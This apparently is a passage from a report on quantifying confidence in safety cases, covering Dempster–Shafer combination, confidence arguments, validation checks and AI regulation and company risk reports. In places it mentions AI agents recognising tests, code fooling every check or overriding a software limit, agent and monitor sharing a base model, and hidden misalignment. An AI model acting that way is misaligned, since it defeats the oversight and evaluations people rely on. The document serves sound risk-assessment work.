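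Nešić and colleagues report that their method gives sensible results on the NASA examples. But they designed it with those examples in mind, so this is weaker evidence than sensible results on new examples would be. The same is true of Bloomfield and Rushby's method.

### Separating disbelief from ignorance

Half of the twelve techniques are meant to show how much an assessor doesn't know. Like the Subjective Logic that Herd and colleagues use, they distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence that is evenly balanced. Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer extended in 1976, lets the assessor leave part of the total probability unassigned.

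In an example from Guiochet and colleagues, an observer of an indicator light assigns 0.2 to "on", 0.5 to "off" and 0.3 to "on or off". The 0.3 is the share of the evidence that favours neither. Belief in "on" is 0.2, and its plausibility is 0.5, which is one minus the belief in "off". The gap between 0.2 and 0.5 represents ignorance.

Audun Jøsang's opinion triangle plots these three quantities as a point in a triangle whose corners are complete belief, complete disbelief and complete uncertainty. An assessor with no evidence starts at the uncertainty corner, and evidence moves the point towards belief or disbelief.

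Dempster's rule combines two independent sources. It multiplies their values, discards the combinations that contradict each other, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Ayoub and colleagues apply it to a claim that a hazard is sufficiently rare:

| Source | For the claim | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Tests | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Combined | 0.815 | 0.111 | 0.074 |

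The combinations that support the claim total 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.66. The contradictory combinations total 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.19. Rescaling to exclude them gives 0.66 / 0.81, or 0.815. The plausibility of the claim is 1 − 0.111, or 0.889. If a decision requires 85%, the threshold lies between 0.815 and 0.889, so more evidence could settle whether the claim meets it. A single figure would not show this. Ayoub and colleagues also suggest that asking assessors for evidence on both sides helps counter their tendency to look only for confirmation.

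Like Subjective Logic, Dempster's rule has difficulty with sources that are not independent, as Ayoub and colleagues concede. Researchers have also proposed many alternative rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that the theory is unsettled.

Conflicting evidence causes a more serious problem. Graydon and Holloway tested a technique by Duan and colleagues, which merges opinions using a formula from Jøsang. In one example, a mathematical proof supports the claim that some software is correct, with 0.95 belief and 0.05 uncertainty. A failed test contradicts the claim just as strongly. The merged opinion is 0.49 belief, 0.49 disbelief and 0.03 uncertainty. The stated uncertainty falls from 0.05 to 0.03, even though the assessor now has two nearly conclusive results that cannot both be right.

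The formula gives this result because it in effect adds up observations, counting the proof as 38 successes and the failed test as 38 failures. The result therefore looks like a well-measured 50% success rate. The software is either correct or not, so this doesn't make sense as it would for a coin. Adding a weak code inspection that found no problems changes the result to 0.51 against 0.47. An assessor should find out why the test failed before merging any evidence.

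### Arguing about confidence in words

An assessor can also examine confidence without calculating it. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues propose writing two linked arguments in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*. The safety argument covers only the system's hazards and how the developer controls them, while the confidence argument gives the reasons to believe the safety argument. They say that mixing the two produces long, rambling documents in which weaknesses are easy to miss.

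The confidence argument attaches to the safety argument at three kinds of point: where subclaims support a claim, where the argument relies on background information such as a hazard list, and where it cites evidence. At each point, the author has to show three things:

- There are grounds for believing this part of the argument.
- The author has identified the remaining gaps in knowledge.
- Those gaps are too small to cause concern.

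An assessor can also use the gaps to decide where to look for defeaters. If nobody has checked a program for infinite loops, the assessor asks how likely a check would be to find one. If nobody has tried to fine-tune an AI model for hacking, the assessor can ask what a well-funded attempt would probably achieve. Hawkins and colleagues leave any numbers to "those who believe that quantification can reap further utility".

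Confidence arguments can grow very large. One of the twelve techniques in the NASA study uses a standard pattern for them that needs at least 51 elements for every item of evidence.

*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler scheme, in which every claim is true, false or uncertain. An assessor may call a claim true or false only if the evidence points consistently one way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, the source is trustworthy and the method is sound. The assessor can also assume a claim is true if someone can enforce it, or can detect when it fails and respond. If a step's side-claim is false or uncertain, the step's conclusion is uncertain.

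Their example is a machine-learning tool that finds cracks in photographs. There is strong evidence that the tool matches human experts on the same photographs. But experts might find more cracks by inspecting the structure in person. Nobody has ruled out this defeater, so the claim that the tool is as good as a physical inspection remains uncertain.

This scheme handles all three NASA tests well. One uncertain subclaim among twenty makes the conclusion uncertain. Splitting a subclaim doesn't change the verdict, and neither does adding strong evidence elsewhere when the hazard list is doubtful. But a case with one small doubt gets the same verdict as a case with many large ones. Hafver and colleagues accept this drawback because they think nobody should accept an argument with unresolved uncertainty. Nearly every frontier AI safety case would be rated uncertain, because it is hard to prove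 that elicitation was complete. That verdict may be accurate, but it wouldn't help a developer choose between two safeguards.

### What validation exists

Graydon and Holloway found only two empirical tests of the twelve techniques. Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to rate the conclusions of short arguments, sometimes twice. A student's two ratings of the same conclusion typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 steps on the rating scale. The technique's results differed from the students' ratings by about as much, 0.7 to 1.1 steps. This is encouraging, but Cyra and Górski used the same ratings to set the technique's parameters. The experiment also measured agreement with students, who may have been wrong.

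In the other test, 21 safety experts watched a presentation about a technique by Nair and colleagues. Thirteen agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments and eight were neutral, but these opinions don't show that the technique works.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has added more new methods than new tests. Bloomfield and Rushby support their method with worked examples and their replies to the NASA study. They hope it will ease the doubts of practitioners, some of whom told interviewers for a 2025 study that a nuanced assessment can't be "reduced to a number". Hafver and colleagues say they have not yet tested their scheme on real cases. In AI, Barrett and colleagues compared the predictions of their panel of language models with the outcomes of 100 forecasting questions. This tests the probabilities an assessor might put into an argument, but not the final figure calculated from them.

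Qualitative methods have this problem too. Graydon and Holloway prefer them to an unproven calculation because, they argue, readers are less likely to mistake words for precise measurements.

### Checks an assessor can run

The easiest check is to recalculate the result from the stated inputs. This reveals the wrong division in the NASA study, the mismatched input in Zhao and colleagues' network, and the likely data entry error in Bloomfield and Rushby's network for software testing.

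Next, the assessor can write down what the result should be for some extreme inputs, then try them. If confidence in a necessary subclaim falls to zero, confidence in the top claim should fall to zero too. If confidence in a side-claim falls to zero, confidence in the top claim should be no higher than the assessor would defend without that side-claim. The assessor can also add imaginary bad news, such as an outside team getting the model to show the skill it supposedly lacks. If the result barely changes, the calculation has the same fault as the averages above.

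Regrouping tests whether the layout of the argument affects the result. The assessor splits some claims and merges others while keeping the evidence the same. In a stricter version, a second team writes its own argument from the same evidence. Graydon and Holloway recommend this comparison because competent engineers will write different arguments for the same system, and a trustworthy method should give similar results for each.

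A sensitivity analysis shows which inputs matter most. Guiochet and colleagues use a tornado graph, which moves one input at a time from its lowest plausible value to its highest and draws the effect as a bar. Take the developer who claims that its model will not raise novices to an apprentice's level of hacking skill, with doubts of 1%, 4% and 1% and therefore 94% confidence. The ranges here are invented:

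| Source of doubt | Estimate | Plausible range | Confidence in the top claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has the skill | 1% | 0.5% to 5% | 94.5% to 90% |
| Users can add the skill through training | 4% | 1% to 15% | 97% to 83% |
| Residual doubts | 1% | 0.5% to 2% | 94.5% to 93% |

If the decision requires 90% confidence, the doubt about further training is the only one that could change the decision by itself, so the developer should study it first. But changing one input at a time can miss the combined effect of several. With all three doubts at the top of their ranges, confidence is only 78%.

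Several assessors should also work through the case without seeing one another's figures. If their results differ widely, comparing their inputs will show which claims they disagree about. Agreement is necessary but doesn't prove accuracy, because a method that always gives the result "medium" is perfectly repeatable, as Graydon and Holloway note.

The hardest check is comparing calculated confidence with outcomes. If a method works, systems with higher calculated confidence should have fewer accidents, but accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential. Suppose developers estimate that each of 100 deployments has a probability of harm below 1 in 10,000, and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. There is still a 90% chance that none of them causes harm, so we would learn almost nothing about the error from a record with no accidents.

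A developer can check its confidence in subclaims sooner. For example, it can record how confident it is that a drill will take the system offline within a day, or that outside testers will not get the system to show a given skill within three months. If it assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 separate predictions like these and only 75 come true, it is overconfident.

The developer can test its rule for combining probabilities in the same way, by also recording how likely it thinks groups of subclaims are to all hold. Three independent subclaims at 90% should all hold about 73% of the time. If each holds 90% of the time but all three hold in 85% of groups, their failures are clustering, and the developer should stop multiplying the probabilities as if the subclaims were independent.

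## Reporting the result and deciding on it

Most people who decide whether to release an AI system will not redo the calculation behind its safety case, so they need a summary that gives the result and enough of its basis to challenge it. The fictional RobotCorp's safety case for its coding agent stated a limit of 1 in 10,000 without giving a confidence level or explaining how the limit was derived. A one-page summary could supply both. Every figure in this example is invented.

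| Item | Specimen summary (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the agent may write code for robots that work alongside people from 1 March to 31 May |
| Claim | The probability of unacceptable harm in that period is below 10 in 100,000 |
| Result | 8 in 100,000, with a range from 4 to 23 |
| Basis | If the safety argument is sound, the probability is 3 in 100,000. There is a 0.5% chance that it is unsound, and the probability is then 1 in 100 |
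| Dependence | Low end: the argument's legs fail independently (0.1% doubt). Central figure: they share two listed causes of failure (0.5%). High end: their failures largely overlap (2%) |
| Doubts that move the result most | Harm if the argument is unsound: 1 in 500 to 1 in 30, which gives a result of 4 to 20. Harm if it is sound: 1 to 6 in 100,000, which gives 6 to 11 |
| Not quantified | Sabotage by an employee; whether the agent recognises tests |
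| Dissent | The outside reviewer puts the doubt at 2%, because the agent and its monitor use the same base model |
| Events that reopen the case | A change to the model, its permissions or its monitor; an injury or near miss caused by the agent's code; an outside team getting harmful code past both checks; the end of the period |

The result, a risk of 8 in 100,000, comes from the formula that allows for the argument being wrong. Doubt about the argument accounts for 5 of those 8, so making the agent's ordinary errors rarer would not reduce the risk much.

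The ends of the range from 4 to 23 come from different assumptions about dependence, and the assessor has not said how probable each assumption is, so the range is not a confidence interval. None of these figures includes the two unquantified doubts, so the true risk is higher if either matters.

### Two disasters and the case for numbers

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and reported that it had a "fair chance" of success. General David Gray, who led the review, later said his team had meant a probability of about 30%. The figure did not reach President Kennedy, and the phrase sounded more encouraging than the reviewers intended. Kennedy approved the landing, which Cuban forces defeated within three days.

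The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the inquiry, found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets had warned that cold could stop the rubber seals from working. They had little data for such low temperatures and could not quantify their concern, and their managers overruled them.

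People who want numbers in safety decisions cite the Bay of Pigs, where a number would have helped Kennedy. People who distrust numbers cite Challenger, but the NASA managers' number did harm mainly because nobody had to reconcile it with the engineers' estimate. A decision-maker is less likely to make either mistake if the summary includes the range, the dissent and the unquantified doubts.

### When the range straddles the limit

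The developer or regulator should set the limit before seeing the result, so that nobody can adjust the limit to fit. If the whole range is below the limit and the unquantified doubts are small, the system can go ahead. If the whole range is above the limit, the system cannot go ahead as proposed. RobotCorp's range of 4 to 23 includes the limit of 10, so the decision is less clear.

Averaging the low, central and high figures doesn't settle the decision here, because the result depends on the probabilities the assessor gives them. With probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, the average is 9.8 and the agent passes, but with 20%, 50% and 30%, the average is 11.7 and it fails. Few assessors could defend one set of probabilities over the other, so it is safer to treat the limit as unmet and change something. The next table shows three possible changes, again with invented effects.

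| Response | Assumed effect | Central figure (per 100,000) | High end (per 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 8 | 23 |
| Test further | A second team with its own methods lowers the doubt to 0.3%, or 0.6% at most | 6 | 9 |
| Restrict use | The agent writes code only for robots behind safety fences, which cuts every risk by four fifths | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| Add a safeguard | A mechanical speed limit lowers the chance of harm to 1 in 500 if the argument is unsound | 4 | 7 |

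Further testing is worth the delay only if a plausible result would change the decision. The result may also be unfavourable, since the second team could find the shared flaw it is looking for. The fences and the speed limit lower the high end of the range without requiring anyone to settle how much the legs of the argument depend on one another. The speed limit has to be mechanical because the agent's code could override a software limit.

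If none of these brings the high end below the limit, or if an unquantified doubt could push the risk over the limit by itself, the decision-maker should refuse. Refusal can carry risks too. If code written by human programmers had a 15 in 100,000 chance of causing the same harm, keeping the agent out could make the robots more dangerous. The summary should give the risk of the alternative if it is known.

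### Who sets the limit

Nuclear and aviation regulators publish numerical criteria. The AI rules in the last two rows of the table leave the criteria to developers.

| Field | Criterion | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years; a large early release less than once in 100,000 | NRC |
| British nuclear sites | Accidents that kill 100 or more people: an upper level of 1 in 100,000 per year and an objective of 1 in 10 million | ONR |
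| Airliners | Per flight hour: 1 in a billion for catastrophic failures, 1 in 10 million for hazardous ones and 1 in 100,000 for major ones | Aviation regulators |
| EU code of practice | Measurable tiers of model capability, with risk estimates as an optional addition | Developer |
| California's SB 53 | Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Developer |

When a risk falls between the two British figures, inspectors press the operator to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. They normally stop asking for more once the risk is below the objective.

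The American figures are benchmarks for judging a plant, and the NRC's guidance compares them with the mean of the risk estimate. The Surry plant would have passed on the 1990 figures for accidents that began inside it, because its mean frequency of core damage was about 1 in 25,000 per year. But the top of the 90% range was 1 in 7,700, which is above the benchmark. If the distribution was lognormal, there was about an 8% chance that the true frequency was above the benchmark.

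Using the mean works for Surry because analysts had a probability distribution for each input. If an AI assessor's range comes from rival assumptions, the assessor has no such mean to compare.

Touzet and colleagues outline a system for AI that is closer to the nuclear one. Developers would build risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. Touzet and colleagues leave the choice of limits to policymakers.

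### The EU code of practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's AI Office was to begin enforcing the Act's rules for these developers on 2 August, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

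Signatories must model each systemic risk and estimate "the probability and severity of harm". The estimate can be a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros, or just a single word such as "moderate".

The code is more specific about the decision. For each main type of risk, the developer must define at least one capability tier that the model has not reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation, later improvements in capability, attackers getting around safeguards, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Including past accuracy gives developers a reason to keep records of their predictions and outcomes.

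A developer may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it has to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again. Its report to the AI Office must justify the decision and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

A report that follows the code would therefore contain much of what the RobotCorp specimen does. It would not need a numerical result, so a developer could comply with a well-documented rating of "moderate". The code's measures on estimating and accepting risk also do not mention dependence between arguments.

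### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk partly by numbers, as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction and a model escaping its developer's control.

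The law quantifies severity but not probability, so a "material" risk could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they define and assess their own thresholds. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. An analysis for the California Assembly calls the law a "very light-touch approach" that focuses on transparency.

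The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This could discourage developers from publishing numbers, since a figure is easier to prove wrong than the word "low". A range with its assumptions stated should be easier to defend than a bare figure.

### What AI companies publish

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI wants structured safety documents written before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) may continue. It acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

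*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news summary by 卜, describes how OpenAI would decide whether to approve a training run. A colleague of the people who wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and assesses the risk separately in a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The summary mentions no numerical limit on risk. Without one, each leader has to decide what counts as safe enough, so two leaders who agree on the probability of harm could still reach opposite verdicts.

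Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also states its main claims about misalignment in words rather than numbers. It calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment (hidden harmful goals that affect a model's behaviour in general) "very unlikely", and says catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

Readers can easily interpret these words differently. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 75% would put the chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards would not contain it at 0.01 × 0.25, or 0.25%. A reader who takes the words to mean 10% and 55% would get 0.10 × 0.45, or 4.5%, which is 18 times as high.

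The words also don't show how the argument combines its parts. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four subclaims, two rated "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". The subclaims draw on earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the training of the current models, and tests of those models' alignment. If the tests cannot detect a certain kind of misalignment, they may also have missed it in the earlier models, so at least two of the four subclaims could be wrong together. One possible shared cause, which Anthropic lists as a limitation, is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

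METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the document. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight and say they worked from the report alone. A review based only on the report can find gaps in its reasoning but cannot check the underlying evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

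Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, describes its thresholds in words too, as "critical capability levels".

The thresholds can also change between reports. Anthropic (2023) released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. Three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, and the August *Risk Report* lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. If a risk is "low" in two successive reports, the reader needs to know whether the threshold was the same in both.

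### Whether safety cases should decide releases

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about auditing safety claims, because companies do not make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove. A numerical claim over a fixed period would be more standardised, but it would still be hard to check against outcomes because disasters are rare.

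In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Safety cases will therefore depend on unprincipled judgements, which commercial pressure will push towards approval. Safety cases also miss dangers that exist before deployment, such as the theft of a model. Westover would start with fixed rules, such as a ban on using AI models less than six months old for AI research.

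A fixed rule is easier to enforce because nobody has to agree on a probability. But choosing six months instead of two or twelve still requires a judgement about risk, and Westover also wants a better science of risk assessment. The objection is strongest where an inconclusive case leads to release. If failure to meet the limit led to refusal, poor methods would result in more refusals instead of more approvals. Commercial pressure would still be a problem, because the developer chooses the inputs and can often choose the reviewer.

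### Revising the estimate after release

Years of safe use can provide little evidence about the chance of a rare disaster, while a single failure can overturn the estimate. Before Challenger, shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss. Engineers put the chance of loss at 1 in 100 per flight, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The safe record had a probability of 79% under the engineers' figure and was almost certain under the managers' figure, so it favoured the managers' figure by a likelihood ratio of only 1.27. The loss on the 25th flight favoured the engineers' figure by a ratio of 1,000. An assessor who began 99% confident in the managers' figure and 1% confident in the engineers' figure would have ended up 89% confident in the engineers' figure.

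RobotCorp's assessor can apply Bayes' rule in the same way. Harm should be too rare for the assessor to learn much from it, so the company also counts near misses, in which the last check stops harmful code. Suppose near misses occur independently, and the company expects an average of two in three months if the safety argument is sound and ten if it is unsound.

| First three months | Doubt about the argument afterwards | Probability of harm in the next three months |
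|---|---|---|
| No harm, near misses not counted | 0.495% | 8 in 100,000 |
| No harm, two near misses | 0.004% | 3 in 100,000 |
| No harm, seven near misses | 12% | 120 in 100,000 |
| One harmful event | 63% | 630 in 100,000 |

Three months without harm hardly changes the initial doubt of 0.5%, because even if the argument were unsound, harm would occur only 1% of the time. Seven near misses put the risk at 12 times the limit before anyone has been hurt, so RobotCorp should suspend the agent. The fall to 0.004% after two near misses is less trustworthy, because the calculation assumes that there would be extra near misses if the argument were unsound. Code that could fool every check would produce none.

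Discovering that a side-claim was false can also count as an incident, even if no harm followed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic disclosed this gap in its August report and downgraded its February verdict. Gaps in coverage can matter more than a filter's measured accuracy. If a filter stops 99% of harmful requests but is off for 1% of them, about 2% get through, twice the 1% expected from its accuracy alone.

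Both sets of AI rules have deadlines for reporting incidents. Under the EU code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Californian developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### When an update voids the case

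Changes other than retraining can also void a model's safety case. Among the reasons to update a report, the EU code also lists access to more tools, more computing power while the model is running, new uses, incidents with similar models, and better testing methods. A developer making a deliberate change must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

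SB 53 requires a new transparency report for any "substantially modified" model, but each large developer describes its own way of deciding what counts as substantial. A developer could make that decision less arbitrary by recording which version and conditions each piece of evidence depends on. At RobotCorp, a move from Gemini 2.5 to a later model would invalidate the capability tests, the measured miss rate of any monitor trained on the old model's mistakes, and the estimated number of near misses. Tests of the mechanical speed limit would remain valid. RobotCorp could keep using the old version while it gathered the missing evidence, if the safety case for that version still held.
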